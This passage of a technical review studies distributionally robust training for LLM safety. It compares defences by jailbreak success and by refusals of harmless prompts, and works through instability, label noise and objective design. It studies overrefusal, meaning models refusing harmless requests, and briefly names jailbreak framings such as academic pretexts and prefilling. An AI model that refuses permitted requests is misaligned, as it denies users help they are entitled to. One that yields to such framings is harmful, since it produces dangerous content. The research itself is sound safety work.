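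DRO could strengthen refusal triggers even in a balanced dataset. Suppose 5% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones are in a low-resource language, and the two sets have equal total weight. The language then gives no information about whether a prompt is harmful. In the running example, KL-DRO with a temperature of 0.5 raises the low-resource share of the harmful weight from 5% to 31% and leaves the harmless side unchanged. Refusals then get 31/(31 + 5), or 86%, of the total weight on prompts in that language. With group DRO, the figure is 95%. A model that used only the language to decide whether to refuse would learn to refuse most prompts in the low-resource language.

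The same effect could explain why selecting the hardest prompts raised overrefusal in the mixed training sets. The researchers did not match the lookalikes to the hardest jailbreaks, so if those jailbreaks use the most elaborate framings, too few of the lookalikes may use similar ones. Matching each hard jailbreak with a lookalike in the same style would test this explanation. It might also keep the safety gain from hard prompts with fewer extra refusals.

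### The trade-off across other defences

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a new defence with seven existing ones on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. None of the methods uses DRO, but the comparison shows how much overrefusal other kinds of safety training cause. For selected results, the table gives the ASR followed by the refusal rate on harmless prompts, both as percentages averaged over several tests.

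| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 13.7 / 40.3 | 46.1 / 13.5 |
| DPO | 5.2 / 55.9 | 16.9 / 59.7 |
| Negative preference optimization | 2.6 / 89.8 | 5.3 / 68.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.5 / 45.2 | 9.3 / 37.5 |
| Circuit breakers with extra constraints | 5.5 / 76.0 | 4.0 / 81.1 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method | 8.6 / 25.4 | 12.2 / 21.0 |

Negative preference optimization lowers the probability of harmful answers, and circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations that lead to them. Models trained with the methods that had the lowest attack success rates (ASR) refused the most harmless prompts. But a lower ASR did not always come with more of these refusals. On Mistral, circuit breakers had both a lower ASR and far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than direct preference optimization (DPO). On Llama-3, the researchers' own method reduced both the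 ASR and refusals of harmless prompts compared with the undefended model. It had less effect on a Qwen model, where the ASR fell by only one point.

To find out why safety training also affects harmless prompts, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations of jailbreaks and ordinary harmless requests. The classifiers separated the two well, but they grouped most of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that tend to draw refusals with the jailbreaks. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from WildJailbreak. These datasets also differ in style and topic, so the classifiers may have learned those differences instead of how the models represent harm.

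#### Giving less weight to ambiguous attacks

The remedy that Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose runs almost opposite to DRO. Their training pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts and answers away from where they were. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between harmful example i and the average harmless prompt that tends to draw refusals, the example's weight within a batch is

$$
w_i=\frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}} .
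$$

This weighting has the same exponential form as KL-DRO, but it gives less weight to examples that more closely resemble harmless prompts. DRO would often give those examples more weight, since a jailbreak that looks harmless is more likely to succeed. Nobody has tested how much the two weightings conflict.

On Llama-3, this weighting alone reduced refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts from 74.7% to 54.6%. The ASR fell from 11.7% to 9.6% on HarmBench but rose from 6.4% to 12.9% on WildGuardTest, which shares a source with some of the training data. On Mistral, OR-Bench refusals fell from 50.0% to 30.4%, but the HarmBench ASR rose from 11.3% to 26.3%.

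The Mistral result may have little to do with which examples received less weight. The experiment used a temperature of 4, so no example could get more than 1.65 times the weight of another, because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1. The published loss also divides by the batch size, although the weights already sum to one. If the code does the same, a batch of four gives the safety term only about a quarter of its usual strength, which would by itself explain both the drop in refusals and the rise in successful attacks.

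### What do tests of overrefusal measure?

Tests of overrefusal give very different results for the same model. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused harmless prompts before any of the training described above. The first, third and fourth rows come from Gupta and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

| Harmless prompts | Refused |
|---|---:|
| Plain prompts from WildGuardMix | 4.5% |
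| PHTest | 11.3% |
| Lookalikes from WildGuardMix | 20.2% |
| Lookalikes from WildJailbreak | 22.4% |
| FalseReject | 44.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 65.2% |

Much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the prompts. OR-Bench contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts on topics that models commonly refuse. Its hard subset includes only prompts that are difficult even for strong models, so a high refusal rate there doesn't mean that models will refuse users that often. OR-Bench also includes toxic prompts, which help identify models whose overrefusal rate is low because they answer everything.

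For DRO, the most useful test is probably harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, because a method that emphasises hard jailbreaks is most likely to make the model refuse prompts of the same form. Testing only plain queries can miss the problem. After random-mixed training, Llama-3-8B answered 83% of plain harmless prompts but only 60% of WildGuardMix lookalikes. WARDEN's evaluation used only simple harmless queries, and even on those, three models answered far fewer than before.

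Researchers also detect refusals differently. Gupta and colleagues used a classifier, while Xue and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A phrase search may miss an unusually worded refusal, or count a useful answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. Xue and colleagues used the same phrases to measure attack success rate, so an irrelevant answer to a harmful request could count as a successful attack. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

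### Refusal rates in frontier models

Current commercial models refuse far fewer harmless requests in their developers' tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports these refusal rates for sensitive but harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The first column is for the programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and the second is for the consumer app.

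| Model | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30–94% refusal rates on lookalikes above, because Anthropic describes its harmless prompts as being about sensitive subjects, not as imitations of jailbreaks. The closest comparison is probably Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on the plain harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, which was 4.5% before training.

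Reviewers of the same model, which underlies both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also found the opposite error. It seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, for instance, it was slightly more willing to adopt an extremist persona if the user presented the task as an academic or historical exercise. Hard jailbreaks like these are natural candidates for extra training weight, and harmless academic or historical requests are the most likely to be refused as a result.

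Users also encounter safeguards separate from the model's own refusals. When Fable 5 launched in June, these safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes caught harmless requests. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, though it still barred some work in virology and toxicology, Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

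#### Would frontier models react in the same way?

The refuse-everything argument and the arithmetic by which reweighting turns a neutral feature into a cue both hold for models of any size. A developer who fine-tuned a frontier model only on hard jailbreaks would therefore have reason to expect it to refuse more harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, though the size of the increase is much harder to predict.

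A more capable model may be better at recognising what a user wants, and so rely less on the form of the request. After hard-mixed training in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model refused 49.0% of WildJailbreak lookalikes and the 3B model refused 66.2%, although the 3B model had refused fewer than the 8B model before training. The researchers suggest that capacity matters, but two models with one run each are too few to establish a trend or extend it to models many times larger.

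Frontier developers also train on far more varied data than a few thousand prompts, but the results on harmless data suggest that variety helps only if it includes the right kinds of prompt. Because frontier models start with low refusal rates on harmless requests, even a small increase would matter. A rise from 0.34% to 1% would mean 6,600 more unnecessary refusals per million harmless requests. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 0.06 points on the 0.34% figure, so its existing test could detect a change of that size. A developer trying DRO on a frontier model could run that test before and after training and add a set of lookalikes, where the small-model experiments found the largest increases in refusals.

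## Why can worst-case training become unstable?

Training is unstable when a model's performance swings from step to step, or when runs that differ only in their random seed produce very different models. DRO is more prone to this than average-loss training because it focuses on the examples with the highest losses. Those examples may be very few, wrongly labelled, too hard for the model, or impossible for any model to fit closely. The remedies for these problems can conflict. For instance, dropping high-loss prompts protects against wrong labels but may discard jailbreaks the developer needs to fix.

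### When one prompt drives the update

Suppose a batch contains eight prompts, six with a loss of 0.1, one with a loss of 1.0 and one with a loss of 4.0. The KL weights depend heavily on the temperature:

| | Equal weights | Temperature 4 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each prompt with loss 0.1 | 12.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Prompt with loss 1.0 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt with loss 4.0 | 12.5% | 26.8% | 85.4% |
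| Effective sample size | 8 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The effective sample size in the last row is

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2},
$$

which equals the batch size when all weights are equal and 1 when a single prompt has all the weight. If each prompt's gradient contains independent noise of the same size, the variance of the weighted update is proportional to 1/n_eff. At temperature 1, the noise therefore has about 2.4 times the standard deviation it would have with equal weights. The model takes a step that suits one prompt, and the next batch may pull it in another direction.

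Some uncertainty sets limit how much weight can concentrate on a few prompts. CVaR over the worst fraction α of a batch of n prompts caps each weight at 1/(αn), so the effective sample size is at least αn. For the worst 10% of a batch of 32, that minimum is only 3.2. A chi-square ball of radius ρ keeps the effective sample size at or above n/(1 + ρ), which is half the batch when ρ = 1.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a matching bound for CVaR, in which the variance of the gradient is at most proportional to 1/(αn). They prove a similar result when the objective subtracts a chi-square penalty. When the objective fixes the chi-square radius instead, in some cases the variance doesn't shrink however large the batch is.

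A fixed radius can cause instability because the worst-case distribution uses the full radius even when the losses are nearly equal. If every loss in the example fell to a tenth of its value, a fixed KL radius would lower the temperature from 1 to 0.1, and the hardest prompt would keep 85% of the weight. With the temperature fixed at 1, its weight would fall to 17%. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, note that stochastic gradient descent on the KL objective generally fails to converge because the variance explodes as the temperature approaches zero. A small radius or a minimum temperature limits the problem. WARDEN used both while re-optimising its temperature at every step.

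Another remedy is to smooth the weights over several batches, as Prompt-GDRO does. *STaR-DRO* (2026) offers some evidence that language models need this. On a task that required structured outputs, standard group DRO improved a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but made three smaller ones worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Their scores on the two main measures fell by an average of 1.9 and 1.6 points. *STaR-DRO* attributes the declines to noisy updates to the group weights, which it argues do more harm in small models. Its method smooths the group statistics and gives easy groups no weight, so comparing it with standard group DRO doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

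*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tested a regularised way of updating group weights while training a language model on general text. At most checkpoints, average accuracy was 0.04 to 0.96 points higher than with DoReMi, an existing method for weighting data sources. The paper suggests that stability may explain the gain, but the accuracy results alone don't establish that.

### Why small batches understate the worst case

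Small batches also introduce a bias, which averaging over more steps doesn't remove. In the invented example from the earlier sections, the CVaR of the worst 5% is 1.20, the loss on low-resource requests. If training instead computes CVaR within random batches, the average result is lower:

| Batch size | Average CVaR within a batch |
|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 1.03 |
| 512 | 1.14 |
| Full data | 1.20 |

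About two-thirds of the batches of eight contain no low-resource requests, so their worst loss is at most 0.40, the loss on role-play jailbreaks. Batches with more than their share of such requests don't offset this, because their worst 5% still has a loss of 1.20. The batch estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. Levy and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case loss in a batch is on average no higher than the worst-case loss in the full data. For CVaR, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn). In the table, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 reduces the bias to roughly a third.

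The bias may matter less in practice than one would expect from these numbers. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet and a mixture of handwritten and typed digits. Nearly all batch sizes above 10 gave only a small bias in the final objective. The main exception was the chi-square objective with a fixed radius on the digits. Batches of 50 to 5,000 examples performed about equally well. On ImageNet, using the full dataset for every step took 27 to 36 times as much computation to get within 2% of the best loss.

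An estimator that combines batches of random sizes to remove the bias was more efficient in theory but noisier. In the experiments, it converged more slowly than ordinary batches of a suitable size.

Safety fine-tuning often uses batches smaller than the range that worked well. WARDEN's version of CAT, for example, has only about eight harmful prompts per batch, and a large neural network may be more sensitive to small batches than a linear classifier. A developer who lacks the memory for larger batches could compute the losses on several small batches, set the weights across all of them, and then accumulate the weighted gradients. This gives the same weights as one large batch but takes some extra computation.

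### When a high loss means a wrong label

A large batch doesn't help if the highest losses come from errors in the data. Suppose an annotator wrongly pairs a harmless question about fireworks with a refusal. A good model will assign that refusal a low probability, so the example has a high loss and DRO gives it extra weight. As the model improves on the correctly labelled prompts, the gap between their losses and the loss on this example grows.

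*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters by training a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With both CVaR and chi-square DRO, test accuracy was lower than with average-loss training and jumped up and down between epochs, even though the training loss fell steadily.

The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under average-loss training, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. This alone doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the problem, because the procedure also removes examples that are correctly labelled but hard. Stronger evidence came from flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which made average-loss training only slightly worse but made both forms of DRO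 inaccurate and unstable again.

#### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose DORO, which drops the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the batch of eight above, dropping the prompt with a loss of 4.0 would raise the effective sample size at temperature 1 from 1.4 to 5.9.

The table shows results on CelebA and on CivilComments, where the model identifies toxic comments. The first column shows how much average accuracy on CelebA varied between epochs, and the other columns show accuracy in the worst group with each method's best settings.

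| Method | Variation, CelebA (standard deviation) | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average-loss training | 0.73 | 53.94% | 64.62% |
| CVaR | 11.53 | 66.44% | 63.90% |
| CVaR with DORO | 4.03 | 72.17% | 68.00% |
| Chi-square | 8.88 | 67.76% | 65.55% |
| Chi-square with DORO | 1.60 | 68.33% | 67.19% |

DORO made training much more stable, though still less stable than average-loss training. The accuracy gains are less certain. On CivilComments, the 95% confidence intervals of CVaR with and without DORO overlap. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint using group labels in the validation data, and they found no satisfactory way to choose it without those labels.

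The best value of ε on CelebA was 0.005. The published algorithm rounds down the number of examples it discards, so at this setting it discards none from a batch of fewer than 200. Discarding one prompt from a batch of eight would require ε = 0.125, which would remove an eighth of the data at every step.

DORO's filter also can't distinguish a wrong label from a successful jailbreak. A loss of 4.0 corresponds to a 2% chance of refusal, which could mean that the request is harmless and mislabelled, or that it is harmful and the model needs much more training to refuse it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data. Even so, *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) added a filter based on DORO after finding that its smoother form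 of DRO still tends to overemphasise outliers.

#### Are Wasserstein sets less sensitive to outliers?

Shen and colleagues compared KL and Wasserstein sets in a small calculation. They took 51 evenly spaced points from 0 to 10, set the loss at each point to its square, and computed the worst-case expected loss around an observed distribution. They then moved the last point from 10 to 12, which raised its loss from 100 to 144, without changing its probability.

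| | Original data | With the outlier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worst case, KL | 49.84 | 53.07 |
| Worst case, Wasserstein | 43.36 | 43.72 |

The expected cost under the test distribution was 35.58 in both cases. The outlier raised the KL value by 6.5% and the Wasserstein value by 0.8%. A KL ball can multiply the outlier's weight, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits how far other points can move towards it.

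For prompts, this suggests that continuous adversarial training should be less vulnerable to wrong labels than KL-DRO, since it leaves each prompt's weight unchanged. But the calculation covers only an unusual input and involves no training. If a harmless prompt has a refusal as its target, adversarial training will also teach the model to refuse slightly altered versions of that prompt.

#### Dr. DPO reverses the weights

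Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, developed Dr. DPO, the method for wrongly labelled preferences that appeared earlier as a baseline for ShaPO. They describe it as optimising for the worst case, but it gives the most weight to the easiest pairs. Writing ℓ for the DPO loss and τ for the temperature, KL-DRO and Dr. DPO minimise the following:

$$
\underbrace{\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]}_{\text{KL-DRO: weights}\;\propto\;e^{\ell/\tau}}
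\qquad\qquad
\underbrace{-\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\ell/\tau}\big]}_{\text{Dr. DPO: weights}\;\propto\;e^{-\ell/\tau}}
$$

Dr. DPO differs from KL-DRO because it trains the model on the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood, which is the one with the lowest loss. In the paper's example, a correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled pair a loss of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, Dr. DPO gives almost all the weight to the correct pair, whereas KL-DRO would give almost all of it to the mislabelled pair.

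Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the labelled preference. Ordinary DPO updates the model in proportion to 1 − p, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. At the default temperature of 1, Dr. DPO multiplies this by p. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so pairs that the model is unsure about now have the most influence. Pairs with p = 0.02 and p = 0.98 have equally little influence.

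The researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, after reversing some of the labels at random. They measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly:

| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 63.63% | 66.22% |
| 10% | 62.27% | 65.38% |
| 20% | 61.28% | 64.19% |
| 30% | 58.54% | 62.65% |
| 40% | 55.23% | 58.83% |

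Dr. DPO did better at every level of label reversal, including on the original data. Wu, Xie and colleagues take the result on the original data as a sign that its labels already contain errors. When GPT-4 compared written answers, it preferred Dr. DPO's to the dataset's chosen ones 56.67% of the time with the original labels and 61.65% with 40% reversed. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so these win rates are probably quite noisy.

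Xu and colleagues also reported gains over DPO with KLDPO, which uses the opposite weighting. The two results are compatible because the methods address different problems. KLDPO is designed for a change in whose preferences count, where a high loss may indicate a neglected preference, while Dr. DPO is designed for data containing mistakes, where a high loss probably indicates one. A developer who doesn't know which explanation applies can have people recheck the small share of prompts with the highest losses before choosing how to weight them.

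### Prompts that are too hard for the model

Extra weight may do harm even when the labels are correct. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from, and that training on them makes its answers worse.

To measure difficulty, they split the training data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed its loss on the other half. They repeated this three times and averaged the losses. The measure seems to capture a property of the examples themselves, since models with different training data and random seeds learned to rank the same test pairs correctly in much the same order.

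They then trained four models with seven to nine billion parameters on two general preference datasets. Removing the hardest 40% of pairs from one dataset and the hardest 50% from the other gave better results than training on everything. On the larger dataset, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. Training on the remaining pairs in random order worked about as well as ordering them from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

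The paper's benchmark table shows larger gains. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Mistral-7B's win rate was 28.9% when trained without the hardest half and 12.5% with standard DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 25.3% and 15.5%. But the DPO results come from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gap. The newer method also favours longer answers, which tend to do well in such comparisons.

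#### Were the hard pairs simply mislabelled?

To check, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset, but this didn't prevent the drop in performance. The test is weak because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three-quarters wrong.

A more selective test used a reward model to find and reverse only the labels that looked wrong. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. This suggests that labelling errors explain little of the harm, provided the reward model can detect them.

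In Qwen models trained on the smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% with three billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. These percentages are uncertain because they come from curves fitted to only ten runs per model. We would expect the increase if larger models can learn from harder pairs. It also means that difficulty depends on the model, and a 7B model did somewhat worse when a 3B model chose the order of its training examples.

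#### Does this apply to jailbreaks?

CVaR with α = 50% would train on exactly the half that Gao and colleagues discard, so their result is a serious reason for caution about using DRO in preference training. Its implications for refusals are less clear. A model may find it hard to judge which of two good essays is better, but a refusal is easy to write once the model recognises that a request is harmful. Recognising this is the hard part, for example when the request is in a cipher or a language the model barely understands.

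In Gupta and colleagues' mixed training sets, the hardest jailbreaks lowered attack success somewhat more than random ones did. But the model could refuse even these jailbreaks at least sometimes, because the researchers had removed every prompt that always drew a harmful answer.

Evidence from reinforcement learning also favours hard examples. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compared ways of choosing a limited number of reasoning problems for GRPO and found that the hardest ones worked best. Problems that the model solved less than 25% of the time gave improvements up to 23.5% larger, in relative terms, than easier problems did.

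When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gets no signal, but DPO keeps pushing the model towards an answer it may not be able to understand. A reasonable precaution in DPO or supervised fine-tuning is to set aside prompts the model never handles correctly and retest them as training progresses.

### When no model can reach a low loss

Some groups have a high loss even under the best possible model. In the earlier example of mixed groups, the lowest achievable losses were 1.0 for harmless prompts and 0.1 for harmful ones (here, jailbreaks). Even after the model reaches both, group DRO keeps multiplying the ratio of the harmless group's weight to the jailbreak group's weight by e^(0.9η) at every step. With η = 0.01, that ratio grows by a factor of about 8,100 over 1,000 steps. The weights never settle, and jailbreaks have almost no influence on training until the model has become much worse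 at refusing them.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing each distribution's loss with the best loss that any model in the class could achieve on it. The difference is called regret, and training minimises the largest regret:

$$
\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta')]\Big\}.
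$$

Suppose the current loss is 1.05 on harmless prompts and 0.60 on jailbreaks. DRO upweights the harmless prompts because their loss is higher. Minimax regret upweights the jailbreaks because their regret is 0.50, compared with 0.05 for the harmless prompts.

Agarwal and Zhang give a simple example where the two objectives choose different models. One distribution always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict a single number for both, and its loss is the squared error. Only two predictions are available:

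| Prediction | Loss, constant value | Loss, coin flip | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

The DRO solution is 0.6. This lowers the loss on the coin flip, which is mostly unavoidable noise, by 0.03 and raises the loss on the constant value by 0.21. The minimax regret solution is 0.3.

Regret can also mislead. In another of their examples, three models have these losses on two distributions (the paper's small positive constant is set to 0.01 here):

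| Model | Loss on first | Loss on second | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.50** |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | **0.51** | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second model, although the third is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. This happens because the first model scores perfectly on one distribution by failing completely on the other, which sets a standard that no balanced model can meet.

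Safety fine-tuning has the same problem. A model that refuses everything has zero loss on harmful prompts, so the regret on any group of them equals the ordinary loss. Subtracting the best loss would correct for the variety of useful answers, but it would not identify jailbreaks that a model can't refuse without also refusing harmless requests. Reference models that also have to answer harmless prompts well would provide a more realistic standard.

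To estimate the best achievable loss, the developer also needs a reference model for each group and must measure its loss on prompts outside its training data. Otherwise, a reference model that has memorised a small group will make the achievable loss look close to zero. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm needs computation proportional to the number of distributions, which is practical for a few groups but not for every possible weighting of individual prompts.

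### Can DRO return the same model as average-loss training?

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when the uncertainty set is an f-divergence ball and the goal is classification, DRO can lead to the same classifier as average-loss training. In that case, the developer accepts the instability without any benefit.

In the simplest case, each prompt counts as either a success or a failure. The worst-case distribution moves weight from successes to failures, but it makes no difference which failures gain weight, so the result depends only on the overall failure rate. Suppose model A fails on 4% of harmful prompts, all of them in the low-resource language, and model B fails on 6% of every kind of prompt.

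| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average failure rate | **4%** | 6% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | **40%** | 60% |
| Worst group | 80% | **6%** |

CVaR ranks the models in the same order as the average does, even though Model A fails on 80% of low-resource requests. Only the group measure reveals this weakness. CVaR is 100% for every model with an average failure rate above 10%, so it can't rank those models.

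Training uses a continuous loss, so different failures do get different weights. But Hu, Niu and colleagues show that for models with a single numerical output, a DRO solution also satisfies the optimality conditions of average-loss training with a steeper loss. For example, if p is the probability of refusing a harmful prompt and the loss is −log p, the exponential of the loss is 1/p. Minimising the KL-DRO objective over the full data at a fixed temperature of 1 is then the same as minimising the average of 1/p. A prompt the model refuses 95% of the time contributes 1.05 to this average, and one it refuses 2% of the time contributes 50. The steeper loss also explains the sensitivity to wrong labels.

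With unlimited data and a completely flexible model, the steeper loss leads to the same decisions as the average loss. Suppose annotators want a refusal for 80% of a group of indistinguishable prompts and an answer for the other 20%. Average-loss training gives a refusal probability of 80%, and KL-DRO at temperature 1 gives 67%. Both models refuse if they always choose the more likely response.

#### When does the objection apply to language models?

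This applies most directly to evaluation. Suppose a developer records one answer per prompt and labels it safe or harmful. Apart from ties, the checkpoint with the lowest worst-case ASR over a KL or chi-square ball is then the one with the lowest average ASR. The developer can avoid this by comparing groups of prompts, or by sampling many answers to each prompt and using each prompt's rate of harmful answers. With these rates, the worst case can distinguish a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 64 attempts from one that always does.

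The objection is weaker for training. Language models sample their answers, so the difference between refusal probabilities of 80% and 67% affects what users see. Fine-tuning also uses limited data and often stops early, so how prompts are weighted can affect what the model learns. Weighting mattered in the CelebA results above, where CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.94% to 66.44% without using group labels in training.

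The objection doesn't apply to group DRO because all the prompts in a group share a weight, so the worst-case distribution can't single out individual failures from across the dataset. Hu, Niu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers in 12 settings, using a KL ball over the weights of either individual examples or groups. Weighting individual examples gave a higher average error than ordinary training in all 12. Weighting groups gave the lowest error under the worst-case change in the groups' shares in 11 settings and practically tied for lowest in the other, though it usually raised the average error. The researchers had chosen the groups to match the changes they tested, an advantage that a developer facing unknown jailbreaks doesn't have.

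## How can worst-case safety be balanced against average helpfulness?

Suppose a model can't distinguish harmful jailbreaks from harmless lookalikes, so it refuses both with the same probability p. If answering a jailbreak has a loss of 4 and refusing a lookalike has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) on jailbreaks and p on lookalikes.

Worst-case training over the two groups minimises the larger of their losses. Raising the refusal probability p lowers the loss on jailbreaks, 4(1 − p), and raises the loss on lookalikes, p. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.8, so the model refuses 80% of lookalikes. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, average-loss training minimises 0.01 × 4(1 − p) + 0.99p = 0.04 + 0.95p, which is smallest at p = 0, so the model answers every jailbreak. Average-loss training would switch to refusing everything once harmful prompts made up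 more than 20% of the data.

If the model has a signal that is right 90% of the time, flagging 90% of jailbreaks and 10% of lookalikes, it can refuse flagged and unflagged prompts at different rates. The policy with the best worst-case performance refuses every flagged prompt and 23% of unflagged prompts.

| Accuracy of the signal | Worst-case training: jailbreaks answered | Worst-case training: lookalikes refused | Average-loss training: jailbreaks answered | Average-loss training: lookalikes refused |
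|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No signal | 20% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Under worst-case training, the loss on both groups falls from 0.80 with no signal to 0.31 with the 90% signal and 0.04 with the 99% signal. The average-loss model ignores the 90% signal because only 8% of flagged prompts are harmful, which is below the 20% threshold. With the 99% signal, half of flagged prompts are harmful. Better discrimination can reduce both types of error at once, whereas changing the weights only reduces one by increasing the other.

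In practice, training can improve a model's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that longer training with its method reduced both overrefusal and the success of prefilling attacks, which supply the first words of a compliant answer. However, general capabilities also declined. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why this distinction is hard to learn. It measured how strongly an update on one prompt carried over to another while a small Qwen model learned to refuse. Throughout training, updates on toxic prompts carried over particularly strongly to harmless prompts that look toxic.

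### Mixing the average and worst-group losses

In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues propose mixing the average loss with the worst group's loss. If L_g is the loss of group g, μ_g a fixed weight and χ a number between 0 and 1, the objective is

$$
(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta)+\chi\max_g L_g(\theta).
$$

This is the same as group DRO with a smaller uncertainty set, in which every group keeps at least a fraction 1 − χ of its fixed weight. In the three-way example from the earlier sections, if χ = 0.25 and μ_g is each group's share of the data, the weights become 60% for plain requests, 11% for role-play jailbreaks and 29% for requests in a low-resource language. The loss is 0.42, between the average of 0.16 and the worst-group loss of 1.20.

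The mixture doesn't guarantee a compromise in behaviour. In the refusal example with 1% harmful prompts, the slope of the objective below p = 0.8 is 0.95(1 − χ) − 4χ, so the best refusal probability is 0 when χ is below 0.19 and 0.8 when χ is above it. Probabilities between 0 and 0.8 are optimal only when χ is exactly at the threshold.

The fixed weights can matter even more. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that they could be equal for all groups. The average loss is then 2 − 1.5p, which is smallest when the model refuses everything. When χ is below 0.6, refusing everything also minimizes the mixture, so the mixture is more conservative than the pure worst-case objective it was meant to soften. The losses of real models are curved, so refusal rates may change more gradually, but a developer should expect some settings of χ to have sudden effects. The appendix reports no experiment with the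 mixture.

### A separate term for helpfulness

Another design applies DRO only to harmful prompts and adds an ordinary average loss on harmless ones:

$$
\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbb E_Q[\ell_{\text{refuse}}]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat P_{\text{harmless}}}[\ell_{\text{help}}].
$$

WARDEN has this form when it builds on CAT. The coefficient λ alone then sets the balance between worst-case safety and average helpfulness. If the harmless data in the refusal example consist of lookalikes, the total loss is 4(1 − p) + λp, so the model refuses everything when λ is below 4 and nothing when λ is above 4.

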